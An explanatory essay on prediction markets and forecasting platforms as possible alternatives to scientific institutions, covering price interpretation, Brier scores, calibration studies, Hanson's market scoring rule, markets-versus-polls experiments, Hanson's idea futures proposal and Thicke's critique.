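# Prediction markets and forecasting communities as alternatives to scientific institutions

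## How markets and forecasting platforms turn opinions into probabilities

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms combine many people's opinions about an uncertain event into one probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. On a forecasting platform, people post probabilities and later receive scores for them, usually with no money at stake. Some writers hold that these methods produce more accurate beliefs than academic science does, and that they could replace part of what scientific institutions do. These institutions are the arrangements by which science makes and checks claims: funding, peer review, journals, replication, expert panels and official statistics. Other writers answer that forecasts only repackage what scientists find, or that markets work best as a tool within science.

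Traders and climate scientists have both tried to predict whether 2026 will be the warmest year on record. On 13 August 2026, a contract that pays a dollar if it is cost 70 cents on Polymarket, 65 cents on Kalshi and 36 cents on ForecastEx, three exchanges for such bets. Brown (2026), in *Fair Value Weather & Climate*, compared these prices with a calculation based on past temperatures and seasonal forecasts of El Niño, the warm phase of a Pacific cycle, which raises global temperature. The calculation gave a 48% chance of a record in the dataset of the US agency NOAA and 53% in NASA's. A second method gave 72% for NASA's. Brown, a climate scientist who works for a brokerage affiliated with ForecastEx, thought ForecastEx's price might be too low.

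Part of this spread comes from definitions. Every contract needs a resolution, a ruling on how the question turned out, based on criteria and a source fixed in advance. ForecastEx uses NOAA's figures, in which 2026 was further from a record. Brown attributes some of the gap between the exchanges to this difference. Three weeks earlier, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, had put the chance of a record at 35% for the average of six global datasets, but at 65% in NASA's and 24% in NOAA's.

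Scientists also disagreed about the same dataset. Hausfather's July figure for the temperature record of Berkeley Earth, a research group, was 66%. Berkeley Earth's own odds were 12% in July and 69% in August, according to The Straits Times' *It’s likely that 2026 will be the hottest year on record* (2026). By 3 November, Hausfather's next *State of the climate* (2026) put the average at 67%, with 97% for Berkeley Earth's data and under 20% for data from Copernicus, the EU's climate monitor. Anyone claiming that a market beat scientists on this question therefore has to specify which scientists, on which date, and using which temperature record.

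The sites differ in who takes part and what they stake. Kalshi is a US exchange regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket is a blockchain exchange where people trade through pseudonymous wallets. Manifold runs markets in play money. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people, and lately AI systems, post probabilities instead of trading. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. It grew out of the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

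Science is a small part of the exchanges' business. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 64.7 million trades on Kalshi up to the end of 2025. Two-thirds were bets on sports and about 7% were bets on weather. The weather share may be growing. Kalshi's climate and weather category was on pace for $1.1 billion in annual volume by August 2026, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026).

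### What a price means

The basic contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 70 cents, someone who thinks the event 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it. Someone who thinks it 60% likely would rather sell, or buy the opposite contract at 30 cents, which they value at 40. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down. The classic account of why this should work, given by Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, is that anyone with news the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price in the direction of the news.

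Some researchers treat market prices as probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses prices in place of true probabilities, which nobody can observe. According to *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a price strictly equals a probability only if traders are risk-neutral (they care only about the average payoff), start from the same background beliefs, compete with one another, pay no fees, and are numerous enough. No real market meets all of these conditions, and violating different conditions has different effects.

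Fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. If a trade costs 2 cents per contract, nobody has a reason to trade at 70 cents unless they think the probability is above 72% or below 68%.

Contract prices also reflect the interest traders give up while the exchange holds their money until the question resolves. At 5% interest, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year is worth about 95 cents today. That price would imply a 95% probability even though traders have no doubt about the outcome. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from the prices of near-certain contracts.

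Risk aversion limits how much people will bet on their beliefs, so the market price depends on traders' wealth as well as their opinions. Economists often model risk aversion with logarithmic utility, on which halving one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with this utility and wealth w, who believes the probability is q, buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, where a negative number means selling. Every buyer needs a seller, so the sum over all traders must be zero, and solving for p gives the average belief weighted by wealth. This weighting is useful if money has flowed to the people who know most, but otherwise the price mostly reflects the opinions of the rich. For example, if one trader with $9,000 believes the probability is 80% and another with $1,000 believes it is 30%, the contract trades at 75 cents, while the plain average of the two beliefs is 55%.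 *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simulation to study how bettors with large budgets can create lasting price errors.

The economist Charles Manski raised a more general doubt, that prices need not match average beliefs when traders differ. Suppose, as an extreme case, that traders are indifferent to risk and bet everything they have. At a price of 70 cents, the buyer of each contract puts up 70 cents and the seller 30, so 70% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 70%, and 30% to people who think it is below. The average belief, weighted by money, could then be anywhere from 49% to 91%. As Le notes, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz later showed that the divergence is typically small. Given enough resolved questions and a way to score them, one can also measure how far real prices differ from real frequencies.

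### Scoring forecasts

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A person who states 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

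Squaring the gap rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event 80% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging down to 60%. (The Good Judgment Project adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question they are double the ones here.)

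Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) rightly distinguishes calibration from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on every day that turns out wet and 10% on every day that stays dry. This forecaster is imperfectly calibrated, because it rains on all of the "90%" days instead of 90% of them, but has a Brier score of 0.01. The second forecaster has what statisticians call discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

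Le measured the calibration of prices on Kalshi and Polymarket with 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts. The method fits the equation

logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). If b is 1 (and a is 0), prices are right at face value. If b is above 1, they sit too close to 50%. On Kalshi the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 at more than a month, which means that a 70-cent contract a month out corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The averages hide large differences between subjects. For politics, between a week and a month out, the slope was 1.83, and 70 cents then corresponds to about 82%. Weather contracts in their last hour had a slope of 0.69, so that 70 cents meant only about 64%. (Both conversions set a to zero.)

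Le suspects that in political markets, large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and keep the price near 50%. This may be right, but it is based on a link between large trades and prices too close to 50% that appeared on Kalshi and did not replicate on Polymarket.

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found a different pattern in 23 million sports trades on Kalshi. Calibration was close to perfect in the middle of a contract's life but got much worse as expiry approached. Parlays, single bets that several events will all happen, cost more than the prices of their parts implied, and the markup grew with the number of events. Errors like these are systematic, so a careful reader can correct for many of them. Reading a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability is a decent first approximation, probably good to within 5 or 10 points for most subjects, but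 less accurate for politics.

### Markets with few traders

Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers through an order book, a public list of offers. This design, called a continuous double auction, works well when thousands of people care about a question. If only a dozen people have an opinion on a question, such as whether a particular experiment will replicate, a trader may find nobody to trade with, and the price becomes outdated.

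Robin Hanson, an economist who has also proposed betting markets on disputed scientific claims, designed a remedy. A program, the market maker, always stands ready to trade, and a formula sets its prices. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

Here qᵢ is the number of shares sold so far on outcome i, and b is a constant that the market's sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount that the purchase adds to C. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of these terms over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1.

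Suppose there are two outcomes, b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3, and a share in either outcome is priced at 0.50. A trader buys 50 shares of "yes". C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4, so the trader pays about 28.1, or 0.56 a share, and the price of "yes" rises to e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.62. Another 50 shares would cost 33.9 and raise the price to 0.73, so each further step towards certainty costs more.

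The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, about 69.3 in the example. If "yes" wins, the sponsor owes 1 for each "yes" share and has collected the increase in C from its starting value of b ln 2. Because C is always larger than the number of "yes" shares, the loss cannot exceed that starting value, which can be seen as the price of the information. A larger b makes the price move less with each trade but increases the sponsor's possible loss. With b at 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could lose up to 693.

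The name comes from the traders' earnings, which equal the change in a logarithmic score (a relative of the Brier score) when the price moves. Someone who moves the price from p to p′ makes b ln(p′/p) if the event happens. In the example, that is 100 ln(0.622/0.5) = 21.9, the same as the payout of 50 less the cost of 28.1. A risk-neutral trader with enough money does best by moving the price all the way to their own belief.

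*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared Hanson's design with the order book, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one or the other. Over 147 questions, Hanson's design had an average Brier score of 0.211 on the 0-to-2 scale, 14% better than the order book's 0.245. The order book did worst soon after a question opened and on questions with few traders, as Hanson's argument implies, although the correlation with the number of traders was weak (about 0.16).

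### Prediction polls

A prediction poll asks many people for probabilities and combines the answers statistically, without any trading. If one person says 40% and another 10%, the plain average is 25%. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project did a good deal better than the plain average by adjusting it in several ways, using settings they estimated from earlier seasons of the tournament.

They gave more weight to people with good track records. If the person who said 40% gets three times the weight of the other, the average becomes 32.5%. The actual weights differed even more. In the ordinary teams of the final season, the most accurate person had about 16 times the weight of the median one. They also favoured recent forecasts, because forecasts that people made early and never updated pull the average towards outdated information. For ordinary teams, the algorithm kept only the most recent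 20% or so of forecasts on a question.

The last adjustment, extremising, pushes the average away from 50% and towards 0 or 1. Each forecaster sees only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If many people with different pieces of evidence all say 70%, someone who had all of the pieces would probably go higher. The formula turns an average p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With *a* set to 1.5, the value for ordinary teams, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The operation multiplies the log-odds by *a*, so *a* is the same quantity as the slope in Le's calibration equation. The project used 1.32 for its best forecasters, which happens to be the slope Le found for Kalshi contracts more than a month from resolution.

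### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large experiment comparing prediction markets with prediction polls. More than 2,400 participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to an order-book market, a poll in which they worked alone, or a poll in which they worked in teams. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers left out the superforecasters, who worked separately.

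The market's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Once the researchers weighted the forecasts, favored recent ones and recalibrated the results, the team polls were more accurate than the market, especially at the start of long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. About twenty questions were enough to identify the accurate forecasters, who tended to revise often and in small steps. People who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who did not.

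One could object that this comparison is between an adjusted poll and an unadjusted market price. The 2024 follow-up partly supports this objection. It covered 136 questions from the project's fourth season and tested both methods with two kinds of crowd: a small elite, whose members had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, and a crowd of ordinary forecasters about three times as large. This time the market used Hanson's design. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale.

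| | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, full algorithm | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The choice of forecasters mattered much more than whether they used a market or a poll. Elite crowds cut the error by about 21%, while the difference between markets and polls was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). When the researchers extremised the elite market's prices as well, using the exponent of 1.32, its score fell from 0.173 to 0.161, which closed most of the gap to the elite poll. Even a plain average of two elite teams (24 to 28 people) beat a plain average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters. The elite crowds' advantage was all in discrimination; both kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated.

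The tie between markets and polls in the elite columns is weaker evidence than the 2017 result, which rested on random assignment throughout. Ordinary forecasters were assigned to a market or a poll mostly at random, but many elite forecasters chose their own method, and most of the others stayed with the one they already knew.

Dana and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different people by having traders in the project's market state a probability each time they placed an order. Suitably aggregated, these stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices produced by the same people's trades, and combining the two was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders evidently had information that their trades did not put into the price, which counts against the strong view that market prices reflect everything participants know.

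The markets in these experiments used play money and had some hundreds of traders, and Atanasov concedes that large real stakes and thousands of participants might have helped the market. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that betting has an inherent advantage over asking people for their forecasts. With good forecasters, feedback on accuracy and sensibly combined forecasts, a crowd does about as well using either method.

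### What "more accurate than science" can mean

Producing probabilities is a small part of what scientific institutions do. Funders decide which questions get money, and referees check papers before journals print them. Other laboratories repeat the experiments, expert panels assess whole literatures, and agencies publish official figures. Six groups maintain the global temperature records that Hausfather compares, and contracts on the warmest year could not pay out without such records. A forecast can compete with science only where science also answers a stated question. Even there, the meaning of "more accurate than science" depends on what the forecast is compared with.

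A market's forecasts can be compared with an individual expert's. Brown gave a 48% chance of a record in NOAA's data, while the price on ForecastEx was 36 cents. A single question shows very little about which forecaster is better, since Brown will have the better Brier score if the record is broken and the market will if it isn't. Over many questions, a crowd has an advantage over one expert that doesn't depend on its members' knowledge, because errors in different directions partly cancel in an average. An average of experts would also tend to beat a typical expert for this reason, so a fair test has to aggregate the forecasts on both sides.

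Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, found that Kalshi's prices had an error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models, across seven US cities. This scientific model is a harder rival than a lone expert because it runs every day and has a long record of verification. But traders can look up the public forecast before they bet, so beating it shows that they added something to it, not that they could do without it.

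Prediction markets can also be compared with the published literature. Journals do not attach probabilities to the findings they print, so a reader who trusts them expects every finding to survive replication, which repeats the same analysis on new data. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled forecasts for 103 published findings. The market forecasts were correct for 75 of them (73%), and the survey forecasts for 68 (66%). Markets can thus identify many of the findings that will not replicate. But Dana and colleagues note that the traders in such markets are typically academics. The markets' advantage over journals therefore comes largely from the private judgement of people who write for those journals.

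## The case for betting markets in place of academic consensus

Long before Kalshi or Polymarket existed, *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) proposed betting markets on most disputed scientific questions. Newspapers would print the odds on their science pages, and the public would treat them as the current academic consensus. Hanson called the scheme "idea futures". The journal *Social Epistemology* published a revised version in 1995, with comments from other scholars.

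### Being popular and being right

Hanson argues that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by impressing their current colleagues, and that it matters much less whether their claims later prove correct. Someone who backs an unpopular idea and fails to get tenure gains little from being proved right decades later, and the colleagues who rejected the idea risked nothing. Hanson asks readers to imagine companies choosing new products this way, with makers of similar products reviewing each proposal anonymously. The proposals those reviewers liked would win, even if the products turned out to be useless.

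He makes an exception for the most experimental fields, where feedback comes quickly enough that people who are disliked but usually right can still build a reputation. He thinks the problem is worst when a question matters for public policy, because the media favour scientists who exaggerate and the public can no longer tell what most experts believe.

Hanson wants to reward people for moving scientific opinion towards the answer it will eventually settle on, and to penalise them for moving it away. He wants the reward to be larger for those who were right when most others were wrong. Bets do this automatically. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if a theory turns out to be right. The theory's supporters risk 20 cents to gain 80, while people who side with the majority risk 80 cents to gain 20. Physicians shut out by the medical establishment proposed such a bet around 1651.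 They offered to divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half of them, and bet 300 florins on which half would have fewer funerals.

Hanson's main historical example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Most geologists called it impossible, and Wegener died in 1930, some three decades before they began to take it seriously. With idea futures, he could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, which implies a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to either bet against him until the price fell or let stand a public estimate that made his theory look well worth studying. Geologists who privately found the theory plausible could have bought contracts without risking their careers.

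Hanson's reasoning about incentives is sound as far as it goes, because bets move a market price and silence and ridicule don't. He has much less evidence for his diagnosis of academia. He cites other critics and gives anecdotes, but he has no measure of how often academics reject correct ideas, and he picked Wegener with hindsight. A market in 1915 would also have had to price all the unorthodox ideas that were rightly ignored. Better evidence for the diagnosis has appeared since 1990. *When are scientific claims and expert assertions untrustworthy?* (Brown, 2025) cites psychology, where researchers who repeated published studies could replicate only 36% of the results, and reversals of official dietary advice.

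### How a laboratory would earn its money back

Idea futures would also pay for research. In one of Hanson's invented examples, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. It spends millions subsidising betting markets on the mass and leaves others to work out who should measure it and how.

Traders soon put the chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts at 5%. Gung Ho Labs estimates that two researchers could settle the question in three years for about $300,000, and goes ahead. By the time it has a result, the market price implies a 4% chance of a high mass, while the experiment implies 0.1% at most. The lab keeps the result secret while it buys bets against a high mass, until the price reaches 2.5%. Then it publishes and tries hard to convince everyone that the experiment was solid. Over the next few months the price falls to 0.7%, and the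 lab starts to sell. It makes $400,000 on its trades, which covers the cost of the research and leaves a profit of $100,000.

The lab has an incentive to be careful, because it loses money if other scientists find a flaw and the price moves back. It also has an incentive to publish, since the price won't reach 0.7% until others believe the result. Hanson concedes that the incentive to publish weakens when a finding's implications are unclear. A lab that doesn't know which way to bet may hold back its data and wait.

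In the story, the lab paid between 96 and 97.5 cents for each contract and sold at about 99.3, gaining roughly 2.5 cents on each. To make $400,000, it would have had to buy about 16 million contracts for around $15 million.

The gain per contract is small because the experiment confirmed what traders already believed. Suppose that the foundation uses the market maker that Hanson designed later, with the constant b set at $1.5 million, and that a lab can learn the answer for certain when the price is 5%. If the mass is low, the lab makes b ln(1/0.95), or about $77,000. If the mass is high, it makes b ln(1/0.05), or about $4.5 million. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to about $298,000, almost exactly the cost of the experiment. The lab would break even on average but lose money 19 times out of 20. (The foundation's own loss could not exceed $1.04 million if the market opened at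 even odds. Most of a large win would come from traders who had bet the wrong way.)

Hanson wants obvious claims to earn little, so this is roughly what he intended. But it makes research a business for organisations that can absorb long runs of losses. He answers that researchers need not take the risk themselves. A lab could pay them fixed salaries, and even use tenure and peer review internally, while the lab as a whole remained subject to market discipline.

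Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raises the basic objection that only an experiment can provide real information about a hypothesis. Few bettors will have run one, so most contribute opinions. Hanson's scheme uses a subsidy to make experiments profitable, which answers the objection if the subsidy is large enough. Without a subsidy, bettors mostly trade on what others have already found.

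### Judges, fools and the rich

Hanson replies to more than thirty objections, several of which concern how bets are judged. A verdict may cost more than the bettors have staked. Suppose two people have bet a total of $10 on whether it will rain, the rules allow the judge at most 10% of the stakes, and a meteorologist charges $5. Hanson proposes an "audit lottery", in which the organisers gamble the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 covers the meteorologist's fee, and if they lose, all the contracts become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. He expects most scientific bets to end without a judge anyway, because the fee gives traders a reason to sell once opinion has settled. To keep judges honest, they could be paid partly in bets that a later, better-funded panel would uphold their ruling.

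He responds to the worry that fools or rich people would dominate by arguing that betting differs from voting, because careless bettors lose their money and therefore their influence. He says most people who trade commodities lose their stake and leave within a year. This is a reasonable account of the long run, but it doesn't guarantee a good price on any particular day. New careless bettors keep arriving, and because the price weights beliefs by wealth, it stays wrong for as long as mistaken bettors hold the wealth.

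The scheme depends most on the assumption that scientific opinion converges, because otherwise nobody can settle the bets. Hanson cites a result from decision theory that two ideal reasoners who start with different beliefs, neither of them certain, will come to agree if they see the same stream of relevant evidence. He adds that human juries usually reach unanimous verdicts. But he notes that people often come to agree faster than the evidence justifies, and he calls for historical studies of randomly chosen old controversies to find out how many were ever settled. He treats convergence as plausible and mostly assumes it. He also accepts that traders have less incentive to correct prices on questions that take many decades to settle.

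Hanson's proposal is more modest than his title. He writes that betting markets cannot "replace all current institutions", and he expects academics to go on publishing papers and sitting on committees. The odds would replace these only as a way for outsiders to learn what experts currently believe.

### Three ways to pay for one study

Arthur Diamond, one of the commentators in 1995, could not see how a donor would distribute money through a market. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) answered by describing how a patron might fund a study under three systems. The study, which another commentator, David Levy, had suggested, would statistically compare how spending on sport and spending on science affect productivity.

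| | Grant with peer review | Prize | Subsidised market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Levy does | Proposes the study, then carries it out | Suggests a prize, then tries to win it | Suggests a question, then trades on what he finds |
| What the patron's experts assess | The proposal | The finished result | The question, and later the actual figures for spending and productivity |
| Who gets the money | Levy | The first person with a good enough result | Anyone whose trades bring the price closer to the outcome |

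In the market version, people bet on future productivity, conditional on how much the country spends on sport and science. If Levy's results differ from the prices, he can trade with the patron's market maker and expect a profit even if nobody else trades. Hanson therefore describes the market maker's bankroll as an "information prize", which many people can share in proportion to what each adds.

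This comparison deals well with some of the commentators' objections. Stephen Dukes doubted that exchanges could handle a huge variety of unstandardised contracts. Hanson replied that exchanges should be compared with other ways of funding research, and that grants and prizes aren't standardised either. Diamond thought donors would need to know which problems scientists could currently solve. Hanson answered that donors can put money on every important problem they can think of, because an unclaimed prize costs them little. When Diamond suggested that the present elite would have the most money to bet with, Hanson said only that it was unclear whether the same people would earn the most under a different system.

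When patrons pay salaries, they bear the risk that research fails, which gives researchers weak incentives. Labs bear that risk when they compete for prizes. Hanson leaned towards having large labs that can raise capital bear it, which fits the numbers in the neutrino example. He admitted he didn't know whether the better incentives would be worth the effort of wording questions, judging them and following prices.

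The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a variant in which the bettors pay for the research. The market keeps about a tenth of the winnings on a claim such as "eating grapes cures cancer" to eventually pay a neutral scientist to test it. In his Overcoming Bias post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, Hanson objects that few people want to bet on scientific theories, so patrons should subsidise the bets instead of taxing them. Alexander would also have science agencies add money to the pot on questions few people understand. Hanson points out that anyone with a bet on the winning side would share in that money, whether or not they had learned anything. A subsidised market maker pays people only for improving the price.

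In the same post Hanson suggests betting directly on abstract claims and settling the bets by what academics agree on in a century or two, if they agree on anything. The market price would then be a forecast of later academic consensus. This is in tension with his complaint that academics reward popularity over being right, because their successors' consensus would then be an odd standard of truth unless fashions and rivalries fade over a century while evidence accumulates. Hanson believes this happens, and he has some support in the many questions that scholars once disputed and now agree on.

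The law professor Tom Bell (2002) gave the proposal a tighter definition, in which a "science claim" is a statement that someone can prove by authoritative means within a specified, finite period. In *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, he describes a market in such claims as "a shortcut to the future" that would answer crucial scientific questions faster, more accurately and at lower cost. His main concern was that US law did not clearly allow such a market. Bell's definition does not specify who counts as authoritative, and for most claims that would presumably be a scientific body.

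### Track records as credentials

Hanson also wanted a public registry of the trades that bettors agreed to disclose. A simple score would be the current value of a bettor's contracts divided by what they had paid for them. He thought such scores might compete with exam grades and publication counts as a way to judge people.

Forecasting platforms later made this possible without money. In an early Slate Star Codex post about Metaculus, Alexander argued that nobody has to take such a site on faith, because it tracks its own accuracy. A degree or professorship shows that other academics once approved of someone, but outsiders can't easily check whether they were right to, while anyone can recompute a Brier score. Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus replied to Alexander that it is hard to know what to do with a lone analyst's "70%", but that one can check the calibration of a platform with hundreds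 of questions.

Checking a record takes more care than this suggests. Hanson's own example is Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather. Over half a year, Corbyn made about 25 bets a month against a bookmaker and won 80% of them. Hanson puts the odds of doing so by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. The range is wide because one wet month can decide many bets at once. A reader of Alexander's post reported finishing well above the median on a site run by Good Judgment by copying a few strong forecasters. A good score is still a reason to pay attention to someone's forecasts, but the knowledge behind them may have come from other people.

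Alexander later made a more ambitious argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*. Suppose the forecaster Nate Silver gives a party a 90% chance of winning and the market price is 30 cents. If Silver is consistently better than the market, anyone can profit by buying whenever his estimate is above the price, which pushes the price up towards 90 cents. So in the long run, either the market is at least as accurate as Silver or traders can make easy money. The same reasoning applies to any other expert whose forecasts are public.

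The argument for betting also applies to choosing between experts, which Alexander considers more important. Suppose a Harvard epidemiologist gives a new virus a 70% chance of reaching the United States, a Yale epidemiologist says 90%, and a conspiracy theorist says 0%. A reader without training in epidemiology will probably choose badly among them. People who are good at judging which experts to trust can make money by betting, so the market price should reflect their judgement. Alexander hopes that citizens who distrust each other's experts could all accept that price, and that this would help democracies out of their "crisis of trust".

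The argument is valid for an idealised market, and Alexander acknowledges the exceptions. The exchange PredictIt capped stakes at $850 per question, so he made a few hundred dollars every election year from a bias he could not bet enough to correct. Fees, long waits and distrust of an exchange can also leave biases uncorrected. Markets also don't always give one answer, as the bets on a record-warm 2026 showed. Even for an ideal market, the argument shows only that the market does no worse than the best public forecaster, and gives no reason to expect it to do better.

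Companies that run markets make bolder claims. Polymarket's website states that prediction markets can often determine outcomes more accurately than experts or polls, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The company's reasoning, that money attracts people who know more, is close to Hanson's. In a 2025 interview with CBS News, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called the exchange "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". The evidence Polymarket cites in its documentation is about election polls, not scientific claims. Coplan says that polls measure how people intend to vote, not who is likely to win.

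### What the view predicts

The most direct prediction is that, over many questions, prices in busy markets should be at least as accurate as the best public forecast available on the same day. Beating the average professor would be too easy a test. Alexander quotes a 2007 passage in which Hanson wrote that markets had at least matched other institutions in every known real-world comparison, though Alexander had not checked each example. Hanson's seven examples include orange juice futures improving on National Weather Service forecasts and horse-race markets beating racing experts. None compares a market with academic researchers on the subject of their research.

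Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket's prices with superforecasters' predictions for 25 interest-rate meetings at four central banks. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.102 against 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells those predictions, and 25 meetings is a small sample. If the result holds up, it refutes Coplan's boast for interest-rate forecasts. It weakens Alexander's argument less, because that argument covers only forecasts that traders can see.

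If Hanson's diagnosis is right, markets should have the largest advantage on questions where fashion or politics distorts academic opinion, and little or none in fields with quick experimental feedback. Prices should also move towards the eventual answer before journals and expert panels do. If markets did equally well everywhere, or did best on routine questions with plenty of data, that would suggest their accuracy comes from averaging and has little to do with the failings of academia.

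If a track record is a better credential than a degree, people's past forecasting scores should predict their future accuracy better than their qualifications do, including on technical questions. Outsiders with good records should also forecast about as well as specialists who have the same information and forecasting practice.

The claim about funding needs a separate test of whether subsidised markets bring about new research at a lower cost than grants. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), by a colleague of Hanson's, declared the idea validated after markets did well at predicting which published findings would replicate. Those markets tested whether prices were informative. Researchers had arranged the replications separately, so traders could profit without running any experiments.

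Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026), in *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets*, put trading volume at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on pace for $325 billion in 2026. Dan Schwarz, a self-described optimist who wrote Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), looked for the public benefits that supporters had promised and concluded, in the follow-up interview *Behind the scenes*, that they had not arrived. This counts against the hope that once betting became popular, people who want accurate answers would pay for them and accurate markets on important questions would appear. It is weaker evidence about how accurate such markets would be, because Hanson had already given another reason for their absence. He thinks most of academia's customers want to associate with impressive people, and few would pay for accuracy.

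## The case that forecasting can serve science but not replace it

Michael Thicke of Bard College accepts much of Hanson's account of academia's problems but rejects his solution. Thicke's *Prediction Markets for Science: Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2017) appeared in *Social Epistemology*, which had published Hanson's revised proposal in 1995.

People who cannot check a scientific claim themselves usually trust it because it has passed peer review or because specialists agree on it. Thicke grants that both can mislead, since referees can be biased and a field can reach a consensus that the evidence does not justify. He thinks existing attempts to fix these problems fail in practice and sees some promise in prediction markets, which depend on neither referees nor consensus.

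His test case is climate science, where voters have to decide whom to believe decades before anyone can see the outcome. He argues that markets work best on short-term questions, while many scientific predictions are long-term. He also argues that contracts have to be based on something measurable, such as average surface air temperature, which may diverge from what people want to know, such as how much the planet as a whole is warming. Finally, he argues that markets with serious money in them could change how scientists choose projects, share results and earn trust, and that the harm from this could outweigh the benefit of better prices.

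### What profitable markets could do to science

Thicke expects problems to start when scientists can make large profits, either because a funder subsidises the markets or because the law allows large stakes. Scientists would then have a reason to move towards research they can bet on, which is mostly short-term and quantitative, the kind industry funding already encourages. If success in markets became a mark of credibility, as Hanson hopes, even scientists with no interest in the money would have a reason to choose topics that suit betting, for the sake of their reputations.

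Scientists who could trade on their results would also have a reason to keep them secret. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, and two labs' unpublished data together justify a price of 90 cents. With Hanson's market maker and its constant b set at $100,000, whoever trades first on both datasets can expect to make about $37,000. The other lab then makes nothing from the same information. A scientist who mentions a result to a colleague may therefore be giving away that profit. Thicke thinks this incentive would slow publication and harm informal communication, and could even make the prices less accurate.

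Hanson's own neutrino story illustrates the problem. The day before the lab published, the market's probability was at least 25 times higher than the one the lab's secret result implied.

Thicke compares this to the licensing of university patents. Most universities earn modest sums from it, but he thinks such intrusions of the market have changed scientific practice far out of proportion to the money involved. He worries most that a body like the US National Science Foundation might replace its grants with subsidised markets.

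Hanson replied in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* that if someone must choose between a rowing boat and a helicopter to reach an island, pointing out that helicopters are slower than teleportation doesn't help. Good work is easier to reward on short-term questions under every institution, so markets sharing this trait doesn't show that they would push science further toward those questions. Every institution also gives people reasons to hold back information until they can get the most out of it. Scientists already withhold data for fear that a rival will publish first.

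A defender of markets can add that Hanson's lab has to stop keeping its work secret to collect most of its profit, and that the market paid it for confirming what most people already thought, which journals rarely reward.

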